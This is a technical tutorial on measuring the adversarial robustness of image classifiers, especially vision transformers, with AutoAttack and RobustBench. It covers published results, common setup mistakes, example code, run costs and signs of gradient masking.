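| APGD-CE | 46 | 19 | 27 | 27/50 = 54% |
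| APGD-DLR | 27 | 1 | 26 | 26/50 = 52% |

Accuracy is always calculated over all 50 images, so each image counts for two percentage points. The final 52% is a demonstration and doesn't replace the network's published score of 59.53%, which comes from the standard version on the full test set.

In this log, APGD-DLR found only one new error, but it ran after APGD-CE had removed the easier images. This doesn't show that APGD-DLR is weak, because the log doesn't record how many of those 19 images it would also have broken. A fair comparison requires running each attack on all the images, which the AutoAttack software offers as a separate option.

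Croce and Hein did this for the models in their 2020 paper. Three of their CIFAR-10 results show how differently the attacks can combine. The first is for the network by Carmon and colleagues. The second is for the more accurate of Wang and Zhang's two defences under AutoAttack. The third is for a defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng whose activation function makes the logits jump as the image changes. The budget is 8/255 for the first two and 0.031 for the third, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

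| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Xiao, Zhong and Zheng | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

For the network by Carmon and colleagues, adding the other three attacks to targeted APGD-DLR lowers the accuracy by only 0.01 points, which is one image out of 10,000. For Wang and Zhang's defence, the combined accuracy is nearly two points below that of FAB, the best single attack, because the attacks succeed on partly different images. For the defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, FAB does not lower the clean accuracy at all, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, produces most of the total drop by itself.

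## Why AutoAttack became the standard test

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually also chose the attack that tested it, set its step size and number of steps, and reported the resulting accuracy. Most used PGD or a weaker attack. Other researchers, including Carlini and Wagner in 2017 and Athalye and colleagues in 2018, retested published defences with attacks that were stronger or better suited to each defence, and broke most of them. Adversarial training was among the few defences that withstood this retesting.

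By 2020, researchers were expected to test a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed for that defence based on how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, even though the defences' own authors had attempted adaptive evaluations.

A defence can show high accuracy under attack because it is good or because the attack was badly tuned, and readers of a paper could not tell which. Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences in 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without retuning for each defence. Researchers also had little incentive to search long for the attack that would most reduce their own defence's accuracy.

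### The evaluation of 49 models

Croce and Hein collected 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, 43 trained to resist ℓ∞ changes and 6 to resist ℓ2 changes. They used the original weights when available and otherwise retrained the model with the authors' code. They then ran AutoAttack with the same settings on every model and compared each result with the robust accuracy reported in its original paper.

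AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The drop was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and for 8 of those it was larger than 30. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, with 52.81% in the paper and 52.84% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images in 10,000. Qin and colleagues had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. On average, AutoAttack needed about as much computation as the original evaluations, so extra computation doesn't explain the drops.

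The new figures also changed the ranking. Among the main CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, a defence by Zhang and Xu had the highest robust accuracy reported in the original papers, at 68.7%. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with plain adversarial training had 47.04%. Under AutoAttack, Zhang and Xu's defence fell to 36.45%, below the older network's 44.04%. Several other defences presented as state of the art were also less robust than plain adversarial training. Of the ten models that scored highest under AutoAttack at this budget, eight lost only 2 to 5 points.

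The sample of defences was not random, because some authors did not reply and others could not supply a model or code. Some of the original figures also came from only part of the test set, so small differences mean little. The study predates ViT, and its evidence for ImageNet was thin. The main results include two ImageNet networks, both by Engstrom and colleagues and tested on 1,000 images, which lost 5.8 and 6.8 points.

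### Why one attack is not enough

The accuracies of three of the CIFAR-10 models, given in percent, show what an author could have concluded from a single attack. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for the defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, where it is 0.031.

| Defence | Original paper | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
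| Xiao, Zhong and Zheng | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

The first row is the less robust of Wang and Zhang's two models. Its accuracy is 69.62% under a good cross-entropy attack and 66.77% under an attack that uses no gradients, which serves as a check for gradient masking. An evaluation with only these two attacks would have seemed to confirm the figure in the paper, but all three numbers are about 40 points too high.

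An author who tested the defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng with FAB alone would have reported its clean accuracy, 79.28%, as robust accuracy.

The network by Mądry and colleagues is an ordinary adversarially trained model. Its accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of one another, and its accuracy under the full ensemble is only 0.24 points lower than under the best of them, so any one of the three would have been enough. But nobody knows in advance which of these rows a new defence will resemble, and running all four attacks means evaluators don't have to guess.

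Targeted APGD-DLR would be the best choice for someone who could run only one attack. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 45 of the 49 models, against 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD-CE and 17 for Square Attack. Croce and Hein also measured how far each attack's result was from that of the best single attack on the same model. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted APGD-DLR. Even 12 points is more than the gap between most published defences and their rivals.

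### The gap on vision transformers

Ordinary adversarially trained transformers show a smaller but consistent gap compared with the broken defences. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested ViT-B and Swin-B, the "base" sizes of the two families, on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. PGD-20 and PGD-100 run PGD on cross-entropy for 20 and 100 steps, and CW-20 runs it for 20 steps on the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. The "modified" rows are models for which they changed how training generates adversarial examples.

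| Model | Adversarial training | Clean | CW-20 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | plain | 62.34 | 32.02 | 33.18 | 32.93 | 28.81 |
| ViT-B | modified | 69.10 | 38.92 | 37.96 | 37.52 | 34.62 |
| Swin-B | plain | 73.33 | 42.31 | 40.72 | 40.30 | 37.91 |
| Swin-B | modified | 74.36 | 43.16 | 41.37 | 40.87 | 38.61 |

Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowers the plain ViT-B's accuracy by 0.25 points, and AutoAttack lowers it by another 4.12 points. For the plain Swin-B, the two drops are 0.42 and 2.39 points. Reporting PGD-100 instead of PGD-20 for these models would make a paper look more thorough but bring its result hardly any closer to the AutoAttack figure.

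One reason PGD overestimates robustness is its fixed step size, which makes the loss level off early, so extra steps add little. But the step size explains only a small part of the overestimate. Over the 43 ℓ∞ models that Croce and Hein tested, the best PGD configuration on cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. APGD with the same number of iterations left 54.00%, and APGD on the untargeted DLR loss left 48.53%. These averages exaggerate the effect of changing the loss on an ordinary model, because they include defences with gradient masking, where attacks that use cross-entropy can fail completely.

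Their ImageNet ResNet-50 is more comparable to the transformers. APGD on cross-entropy left its accuracy at 31.0%, about the same as untargeted DLR, while targeted DLR lowered it to within 0.1 points of the ensemble's 27.6%. For this network, the gain came from trying different target classes. Extra steps can't replace that, because they only move an untargeted attack further towards the wrong class it is already approaching.

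The CW-20 column fits this explanation. Switching to the untargeted CW loss lowers the plain ViT-B's accuracy by about one point and raises the plain Swin-B's by one and a half, so neither untargeted loss is reliably stronger, and neither lowers accuracy nearly as much as AutoAttack. However, Mo and colleagues report only the combined AutoAttack score, so the role of the targets for transformers is inferred from results on convolutional networks.

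PGD overestimates the robustness of some models more than others, which can distort comparisons between them. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues trained the same small Swin network with TRADES and with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified training images differently. MART had higher accuracy under PGD-20, 49.82% to 49.30%, but TRADES had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 45.74% to 44.54%.

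### RobustBench and its admission rules

AutoAttack gave authors a common procedure, but they still ran it themselves and published the results in separate papers. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to collect the scores in one public table and check them. There were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and earlier attempts to track defences had flaws. RobustML, a website that collected claims about defences, ran no attacks itself and relied on outsiders, who tested the entries too rarely. DEEPSEC, a benchmark that paired many attacks with many defences, averaged over the attacks instead of taking the worst case. Competitions in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they captured only the best defences at the time.

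RobustBench has no deadline, and its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models independently of the authors. They accept only classifiers that meet three conditions, which are meant to keep out defences that make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

- **Its gradients with respect to the image are not zero in general.** A defence that rounds pixel values to a few levels breaks this rule, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value, and so the output, exactly as it was. Gradient-based attacks then have nothing to follow, and attacks without gradients are generally weaker. An attacker can substitute a smooth approximation for the rounding when computing gradients, but has to choose one to suit the defence, which is hard to standardise.
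- **It always gives the same output for the same image.** For a model with random predictions, robust accuracy itself needs a different definition. Averaging the noisy gradients, as AutoAttack's "rand" version does, helps but isn't always enough, as Tramèr and colleagues showed.
- **It does not run an optimisation procedure while making a prediction.** Some defences adjust the image or an internal representation over many steps before they classify it. Computing a gradient through all those steps is very difficult or extremely expensive, and attackers usually need a combination of hand-made losses instead.

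An ordinary vision transformer meets all three conditions because, once its training-time randomness is switched off, it is a fixed sequence of operations with useful gradients. The rules exclude some legitimate research, since randomisation can improve robustness and can even help to prove it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred to list fewer defences and have reliable numbers. They promise to relax the conditions if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences appear.

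New entries also need a publicly available paper, and the authors must share the trained weights with the maintainers, though not necessarily with the public. The maintainers can temporarily list a model based on the authors' own AutoAttack run, but they mark the score as unverified and may remove the entry if they never receive the weights.

Anyone can submit a stronger evaluation than AutoAttack for a model on the leaderboard, and a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has found. The top CIFAR-10 entry in the RobustBench paper has 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a best known value of 66.56%, because its authors also ran an attack called MultiTargeted.

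### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

An objection to AutoAttack is that it runs the same steps on every model, so a defence can score well by interfering with those steps, whether or not its designers meant it to. The code is public, so a designer can also keep adjusting a defence until its score rises. Tramèr and colleagues argue that automated tests cannot replace an attacker who studies how the defence works and targets its weakest part. They note that AutoAttack had only partly succeeded on two defences that they and Croce and Hein had both attacked.

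Adaptive attacks take an expert's time, and the result depends on the expert. If two people attack two defences with different methods, a five-point difference in accuracy may come from the attackers rather than the defences. The thirteen broken defences are also evidence that adaptive evaluation isn't a sufficient standard, since their original authors had attempted it and failed. Tramèr and colleagues chose these defences for their value as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. AutoAttack needs no tuning, different groups can compare its results, and readers don't have to trust the authors' skill or willingness to break their own work.

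Croce and colleagues observe that many of the defences broken by adaptive attacks share a few features that stop standard attacks from working. The three admission conditions exclude defences with those features. For the remaining defences, they use AutoAttack as the baseline and also invite adaptive attacks, partly to discourage people from tailoring defences to AutoAttack.

They also report that the defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng meets the conditions, yet running Square Attack 30 times instead of once cut its accuracy from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%. They argue that AutoAttack had not failed completely, since it had already reduced the claimed accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%. This is a fair argument for using AutoAttack to expose inflated claims, but a weaker one for treating its score as a measurement, because the true accuracy is at most 7.40%, less than half of what AutoAttack reported.

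The disagreement is therefore about how well-behaved the admitted models are. For the top entries, outside evaluations have mostly improved on AutoAttack by a few hundredths of a point, which suggests that such cases are rare. But many of those evaluations used attacks closely related to AutoAttack's own components, such as MultiTargeted, so they are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker with a new idea could do. Croce and Hein never claimed that AutoAttack was the ultimate attack, and a minimal test leaves room for adaptive attacks whenever a defence adds something unusual to the model.

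### Rival ensembles

Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if another standardised attack consistently beat it on a wide set of models using a similar amount of computation. At least two groups have tried to build a better ensemble by letting an algorithm choose the attacks.

In 2021, Mao and colleagues introduced Composite Adversarial Attack (CAA), which chains attacks so that each one starts from the image the last one produced. An evolutionary search looks for chains that succeed often in few steps. CAA works best when it builds a separate chain for every defence. Even then, it improved little on AutoAttack in the comparison by Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Of the 13 models with CAA results, CAA gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on seven, by at most 0.15 points, the same accuracy on four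 and a higher one on two.

Liu and colleagues built a rival to both, called AutoAE. Like AutoAttack, it runs its attacks separately and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. It assembles the ensemble greedily. Let $Q(A)$ be the share of images that the ensemble $A$ breaks. At every round, the algorithm considers each attack $a$ in its pool with each permitted number of steps $t$, and adds the pair with the highest value of

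$$\frac{Q(A \text{ with } a \text{ run for } t \text{ steps}) - Q(A)}{t}$$

The procedure adds the attack that breaks the most new images per step. If one attack breaks 40% of the images in 100 steps and another breaks 48% in 200, the procedure adds the first, which gains 0.4 points per step against 0.24 for the second. If the second attack then breaks only 10% of the images beyond those already broken, it gains just 0.05 points per step, and a weaker attack that succeeds on different images may be the better addition. The procedure stops when no attack improves the ensemble or when the next addition would exceed a limit, here 1,000 steps in total. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting ensemble breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best ensemble of the same length. The guarantee covers only the model used to build the ensemble.

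AutoAE consists of one attack ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each built using an older CIFAR-10 model and run unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench entries as of January 2022. On 29 of these, it found a lower accuracy than any earlier attack had. Its margins over AutoAttack were small on CIFAR, though. AutoAE matched AutoAttack on 11 of the 45 models and beat it by at most 0.1 points on another 25. The largest difference, 3.28 points on one ℓ2 model, needs an independent check because the gain on the other ℓ2 models never exceeds 0.1 points.

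AutoAE lowered scores by a larger margin on ImageNet, by 0.18 to 1.44 points across the five models, and reversed the order of two of them. The fourth and fifth models score 26.24% and 25.32% under AutoAttack, but 24.80% and 25.00% under AutoAE. ImageNet models whose AutoAttack scores differ by less than about a point may therefore rank differently under a better attack.

AutoAE also nominally needs less computation than AutoAttack, with a limit of 1,000 steps compared with up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries per image. But part of that saving comes from using only gradient-based attacks. All 45 test models had already passed RobustBench's admission rules. On a defence like the one by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, where Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy, an ensemble without a gradient-free attack could easily give a much higher accuracy than AutoAttack does. AutoAE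 is therefore better for ranking models that have already been vetted, but riskier for testing a defence that nobody has examined yet.

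## Running the evaluation on a vision transformer

AutoAttack has no attack settings to tune, but the evaluator still chooses which weights to test, what the model function contains and which images to attack. A mistake in any of these choices can shift the score by more than the gap between two published defences, often without an error message. The steps below are in the order an evaluator should take them.

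### Choosing the checkpoint

Training code saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The last checkpoint isn't always the most robust. Late in adversarial training, accuracy under attack can fall on new images while it still rises on the training images, a problem known as robust overfitting. Many researchers therefore run a fast attack on every checkpoint and keep the one with the highest accuracy.

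The images used to choose a checkpoint should come from the training set and be held out from training. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, describe how Wang and colleagues did this for CIFAR in 2023. They set aside the first 1,024 training images and measured accuracy on them under 40-step PGD after every epoch. Wu and colleagues instead used the last checkpoint, which requires no selection and leaves every image available for training, but is risky if robust accuracy is already falling by then.

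Choosing a checkpoint by its test-set accuracy inflates the reported score, because the highest score is partly due to chance. If 20 checkpoints all had a true robust accuracy of 50%, and each were measured on 1,000 test images with independent errors, the best would score about 53%. Real checkpoints share most of their errors, so the effect is smaller, but it always raises the score. The inflation shows up only as a lower score on fresh images, which few people measure.

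This mistake is easy to make on ImageNet because researchers use its "validation" set as the test set. Debenedetti and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest test-set accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. The resulting inflation in AutoAttack accuracy is probably small, since they didn't use AutoAttack to choose the checkpoint, but choosing it on held-out training images would have avoided this source of inflation.

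### Setting up the model function

AutoAttack calls one function, which takes a batch of images and returns a score for every class. That function has to meet four requirements.

**Evaluation mode.** Evaluation mode stops the network from switching off random parts of itself, as it often does in training, and makes batch normalisation use stored averages. ViT has no batch normalisation, but XCiT has it in the convolutions that link neighbouring patches. In training mode, those layers use averages over the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in its batch. AutoAttack regroups the images after each attack, so an adversarial example that worked in one batch may fail in the next. Clean accuracy that changes between runs or with the batch size is a symptom of a model left in training mode.

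Debenedetti and colleagues ran into this problem when a bug in the software for their TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, forced them to generate training attacks in training mode. They ran AutoAttack on GPUs instead, with the model in evaluation mode.

The function must return logits, the raw scores before a final softmax turns them into probabilities. If it returns probabilities instead, the logits (500, 300, 100, 0) become exactly (1, 0, 0, 0) after rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. The DLR loss is then −1 instead of −0.5, and its gradient is zero, so the attack makes no progress and the model looks robust. Printing the output for one image reveals the mistake, because probabilities are never negative and sum to 1.

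AutoAttack takes images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and with the colour channels before the height and width. It clips every image to this range and measures ε on the same scale.

Most networks normalise their input by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. This has to happen inside the function being attacked, after the attack has changed the image. For example, one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and colleagues' code subtracts 0.4914 from the red channel and divides by 0.2471 as the first step of its forward pass.

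If the data loader normalised the images instead, a budget of ε = 8/255 would allow a change of only 8 × 0.2471, or about 2 pixel levels. A home-made PGD attack that doesn't clip to the valid range would then give a plausible accuracy that is far too high. AutoAttack clips inputs to the range 0 to 1, which on the normalised scale covers only red values from about 125 to 188. It would move every darker or brighter value into that range, and the largest recorded change would be near 2 instead of 0.031. Rescaling ε doesn't fully fix this, because each channel has its own standard deviation and AutoAttack accepts only one ε.

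Clean accuracy is worth measuring through the finished function before starting any attack. A value well below the known one usually means the code normalises twice or not at all.

### Resolution and cropping

The attack changes the image that enters the function, so resizing before that point is part of the data and resizing after it is part of the model. Moving the resize across that point changes the threat model even if ε stays the same.

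ImageNet evaluations usually resize and crop each image first, then attack it at the network's input size. A typical recipe resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224×224. If the function did the cropping, the attacker could still set every pixel the network sees, and under ℓ∞ the true robust accuracy would stay the same. But on a 256×256 image, 23% of the pixels would have no effect, and Square Attack would waste queries on them. Shrinking the image inside the function has a larger effect. Each pixel the network sees is then a blend of several original pixels, and neighbouring blends overlap, so the attacker can no longer set each one freely and the score will tend to rise.

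For CIFAR, by contrast, a transformer that takes 224×224 inputs needs the enlargement inside the function passed to AutoAttack, because the threat model applies to the 32×32 image. Attacking the enlarged image would let the attacker change 150,528 values instead of 3,072. It would also change the meaning of an ℓ2 budget. If the enlargement copies each pixel into a 7×7 block, it multiplies the ℓ2 norm of any change by 7, so a budget of 0.5 on the small image corresponds to 3.5 on the large one.

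Many CIFAR transformers avoid enlarging the images. XCiT normally cuts an image into patches of 16×16 pixels, which would leave four patches in a CIFAR image. Debenedetti and colleagues changed the stride of its first two convolutions from 2 to 1, which gives 64 patches of 4×4 pixels. Wu and colleagues used patches of 2×2 pixels.

Croce and colleagues let each ImageNet model on RobustBench use its own resolution and cropping, and treat these as design choices like the architecture. They apply ε = 4/255 at every resolution, since an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately. They acknowledge that the attacker's search space is not fully comparable between models as a result. An attacker can change almost three times as many values in a 384×384 input as in a 224×224 input.

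Library versions can slightly change the measured accuracy. Croce and colleagues saw the clean accuracy of one ImageNet model vary by up to 0.16 points, or 8 images in 5,000, between versions of PyTorch and torchvision. They suspected small differences in resizing and pinned the versions they use. A preprocessing mistake had a larger effect on their separate leaderboard for corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Their code resized and cropped images that were already 224×224, and correcting it swapped the top two models.

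### Numerical precision

The evaluation should run in 32-bit arithmetic, even if training used 16 bits to save time. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) studied the ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 image encoders from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. It found that attacks were significantly stronger in 32 bits than in 16, so it used 32 bits throughout.

Arithmetic suggests two causes. The first is that small numbers round to zero sooner, because the usual 16-bit format cannot hold positive numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A wrong class therefore gets a probability of exactly zero once its logit is about 17 below the correct one, whereas in 32 bits the gap has to be over 100. Gradients inside the network can also round to zero. Training software usually multiplies the loss by a large constant to prevent this, but an attack may run without that protection.

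The second cause is rounding the image. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about an eighth of a pixel level apart. With ε = 4/255, APGD's steps can shrink to a thirty-second of a level, and rounding then removes them. The bfloat16 format, common on machine-learning chips, is coarser, with neighbouring values a full level apart.

Too little numerical precision makes a model look more robust than it is. Rerunning the attack on a few hundred images in 32 bits is a quick check. If accuracy under attack clearly drops, the 16-bit score is unusable.

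### Test images and attack settings

Evaluations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 conventionally use all 10,000 test images. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues chose a fixed random set of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images and published the image IDs. Other groups use the same images, including Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *EasyRobust*, a toolkit with several adversarially trained ViT and Swin models.

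The score varies slightly with the images selected. Mo and colleagues report 74.36% clean accuracy and 38.61% AutoAttack accuracy for their best Swin-B, while RobustBench lists 74.66% and 38.30%. With 5,000 images, each image counts for 0.02 percentage points, so every score ends in an even digit and 38.61% is impossible. Different images therefore probably explain at least part of the difference.

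Four settings remain:

- **Norm.** `Linf`, `L2` or `L1`, matching the threat model.
- **ε.** Writing it as a fraction, such as `8/255`, avoids rounding and scale errors. Entering 8 would let the attacker repaint the whole image, and accuracy would collapse.
- **Version.** `standard` for an ordinary transformer. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* describes its test as AutoAttack but names only the cross-entropy and DLR losses, so its scores may not be comparable with those from the full ensemble.
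- **Seed.** Any fixed number makes the run easier to repeat. The choice hardly affects the result: when Croce and colleagues evaluated four models with four seeds each, the standard deviation was never more than 0.018 points.

### The code

The first example evaluates an XCiT from the Model Zoo on CIFAR-10. Its function already includes any normalisation.

```python
import torch
from robustbench.data import load_cifar10
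from robustbench.utils import load_model
from autoattack import AutoAttack

x, y = load_cifar10(n_examples=10000)
model = load_model(model_name='Debenedetti2022Light_XCiT-S12',
                   dataset='cifar10', threat_model='Linf')
model = model.to('cuda').eval()

adversary = AutoAttack(model, norm='Linf', eps=8/255,
                       version='standard', log_path='xcit_s12.txt')
adversary.seed = 0
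x_adv = adversary.run_standard_evaluation(x, y, bs=128)
```

The second evaluates a new ImageNet transformer, `vit`, which expects normalised inputs. A small wrapper moves the normalisation inside the function. The mean and standard deviation must be the ones used in training.

```python
import torch
from torchvision.transforms import CenterCrop, Compose, Resize, ToTensor
from robustbench import benchmark

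class WithNormalisation(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, net, mean, std):
        super().__init__()
        self.net = net
        self.register_buffer('mean', torch.tensor(mean).view(1, 3, 1, 1))
        self.register_buffer('std', torch.tensor(std).view(1, 3, 1, 1))

    def forward(self, x):      # x lies between 0 and 1
        return self.net((x - self.mean) / self.std)      # logits

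prep = Compose([Resize(256), CenterCrop(224), ToTensor()])
model = WithNormalisation(vit, mean=(0.485, 0.456, 0.406),
                          std=(0.229, 0.224, 0.225)).eval()
clean_acc, robust_acc = benchmark(
    model, dataset='imagenet', threat_model='Linf', eps=4/255,
    n_examples=5000, preprocessing=prep, batch_size=64,
    data_dir='/data/imagenet', device=torch.device('cuda:0'))
```

RobustBench downloads the CIFAR images automatically, but the ImageNet licence requires users to download the images themselves. The `benchmark` call returns only the two accuracies, so an evaluator who wants to keep the adversarial images has to call `AutoAttack` directly, as in the first example.

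### Checking the output

AutoAttack's log starts with clean accuracy and gives the number of successes for each attack. Just before the final robust accuracy comes a line of checks, such as this one from Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tutorial:

```
max Linf perturbation: 0.03137, nan in tensor: 0, max: 1.00000, min: 0.00000
```

The largest perturbation should equal ε up to rounding (0.03137 for ε = 8/255). A larger value means the attack left the threat model, most often because the inputs weren't between 0 and 1. Zero means no attack succeeded on any image. The count of NaN values should be zero, and every pixel value should be between 0 and 1.

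The number of images still classified correctly after the last attack, divided by the size of the whole test set, must also equal the reported score. This check turns up an inconsistency in the paper by Debenedetti and colleagues. In their discussion of XCiT-S12, they write that 2,344 of the 5,000 ImageNet images withstood all four attacks, which is 46.88%. Their tables give the model 41.78%, or 2,089 images, so the two figures cannot describe the same run.

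Finally, the evaluator can feed the returned images back through the model and measure its accuracy again. This accuracy should match the logged value, apart from a few images that lie almost exactly on the decision boundary. A larger gap suggests randomness in the model or predictions that depend on the batch.

### What a run costs

Each gradient iteration takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A backward pass that computes only the gradient for the image takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so an iteration counts as two passes below. A Square Attack query is one forward pass. The table omits small extras such as the passes FAB uses to check its new images.

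| What happens to the image | Gradient iterations | Queries | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| APGD-CE succeeds | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR succeeds | 200 to 1,000 | 0 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Every attack fails | 100 + 900 + 900 = 1,900 | 5,000 | 8,800 |

An image that survives every attack takes 44 times as many passes as one broken by the first attack. For a CIFAR-10 model with 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, the 6,000 surviving images take 52.8 million passes. If APGD-CE breaks 2,700 of the other correctly classified images and targeted APGD-DLR breaks the remaining 300, those add only about 1 million. If APGD-CE breaks every correctly classified image for an undefended model with 95% clean accuracy, the evaluation takes 1.9 million passes, so evaluating the robust model takes about 28 times as long.

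Measured times fit this count. On one V100 GPU, Croce and colleagues timed the evaluation of two CIFAR-10 models with the same convolutional architecture, WideResNet-28-10. The evaluation took 11.8 hours for the ℓ∞ model, which had 62.82% robust accuracy, and 15.1 hours for the ℓ2 model, which had 78.80%. The ℓ2 model classified 25% more images correctly under attack, and its evaluation took 28% longer. Evaluating a small ResNet-18 with 25.31% robust accuracy on ImageNet took 1.6 hours.

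*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) times AutoAttack and several single 100-step attacks on a robust Swin-B transformer, using one RTX 3090 GPU. AutoAttack took 25 to 32 times as long as each single attack. The 60% example above gives a ratio of 27. The paper estimates that AutoAttack would need several months to run on its main test set of about a million web images.

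Papers with AutoAttack scores for ViT-B or Swin-L seldom give the run time, so it is best to time a few batches and extrapolate. With $n$ test images, an expected robust accuracy $R$ written as a fraction, and measured times per image of $g$ for a gradient iteration and $f$ for a forward pass,

$$\text{run time} \approx n R\,(1900\,g + 5000\,f)$$

Suppose a GPU runs 600 forward passes or 300 gradient iterations a second. Each surviving image then takes about 15 seconds, and an ImageNet run with 3,000 survivors takes about 12 hours. The evaluator can split the test set across several GPUs and add up the survivors, because each image's result is independent of the others.

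### Cheaper tests during development

AutoAttack takes too much compute to use on every training run, so researchers usually develop with a weaker test and save AutoAttack for the final models. The compute figures below are for an image that the model still classifies correctly after every attack.

| Test | Passes | Share of full cost |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 40 | 0.5% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR, 3 classes, 20 iterations each | 120 | 1.4% |
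| APGD-CE | 200 | 2.3% |
| APGD-CE and targeted APGD-DLR, as in the standard version | 2,000 | 23% |
| Full AutoAttack | 8,800 | 100% |

The test with three target classes offers the best balance between compute and accuracy. Croce and colleagues used it to study differences between classes on CIFAR-10, and its results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. That average is over convolutional models, so a particular transformer could differ by more.

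Running only the first two attacks of the standard version is safer but takes more compute. Debenedetti and colleagues found that after these two, FAB broke only one more ImageNet image and Square Attack none, though the inconsistency in their survivor count makes it unclear which model this describes. The last two attacks account for 77% of the compute. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) likewise attributes most of the accuracy loss to the first two attacks. It uses them during development, and reduces compute further by testing on 128 images for quick checks and 1,024 for detailed ones.

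Plain PGD is acceptable for following a trend within one model. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) uses AutoAttack for the main scores of its Swin models and 100-step PGD for curves that cover many values of ε.

PGD is less reliable for choosing between models. Debenedetti and colleagues first trained the large XCiT-L12 on one-step attacks and compared it with the medium-sized XCiT-M12 on the 5,000 ImageNet images.

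| Model | PGD, 10 steps | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12, first version | 52.22 | 46.14 | 43.78 |
| XCiT-M12 | 51.50 | 47.58 | 45.24 |

The larger model ranked first under PGD but second under both APGD-CE and AutoAttack. The researchers then retrained it with two-step attacks, and it reached 47.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. If they had relied on PGD, they might have kept the weaker version. APGD-CE was enough to reveal the problem, and it used a small fraction of the compute AutoAttack needs.

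Scores from attacks that take less compute should also be labelled separately from AutoAttack scores. Wu and colleagues used 40-step PGD to choose the proportion of generated images in CIFAR-10 training. Their caption says so, but the column heading is "AA", the usual abbreviation for AutoAttack. The best value in that column is 73.77%, for a ViT-B/2 trained for 1,000 epochs. The same architecture trained for 2,000 epochs reached 71.31% under AutoAttack. A reader who trusted the heading would think the shorter training run gave the better result.

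The full standard version is necessary for any score reported as robust accuracy or compared with a published AutoAttack score. It is also necessary, even early in development, when a model contains an unusual activation function or input transformation. The faster tests in the table all use gradients, so they could miss the weakness of a defence like Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's, which was most vulnerable to the gradient-free Square Attack.

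## Checking whether a score can be trusted

A correctly configured AutoAttack run can still give a score far above the true robust accuracy. The usual cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them. AutoAttack's log often contains signs of masking, but some failures don't show up there, so a clean log is not enough to trust the score of an unusual defence.

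### What the failures look like in the log

Very large logits make cross-entropy gradients vanish but don't affect the DLR loss. When this happens, the log shows APGD-CE breaking few images and targeted APGD-DLR breaking many. For the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, the two attacks left accuracies 38 points apart, whereas a gap of 2 to 4 points is common for an ordinary adversarially trained model. A large gap is a reason to examine the model more closely, but it doesn't prove that the final score is wrong, because the second attack may have broken the images that the first missed.

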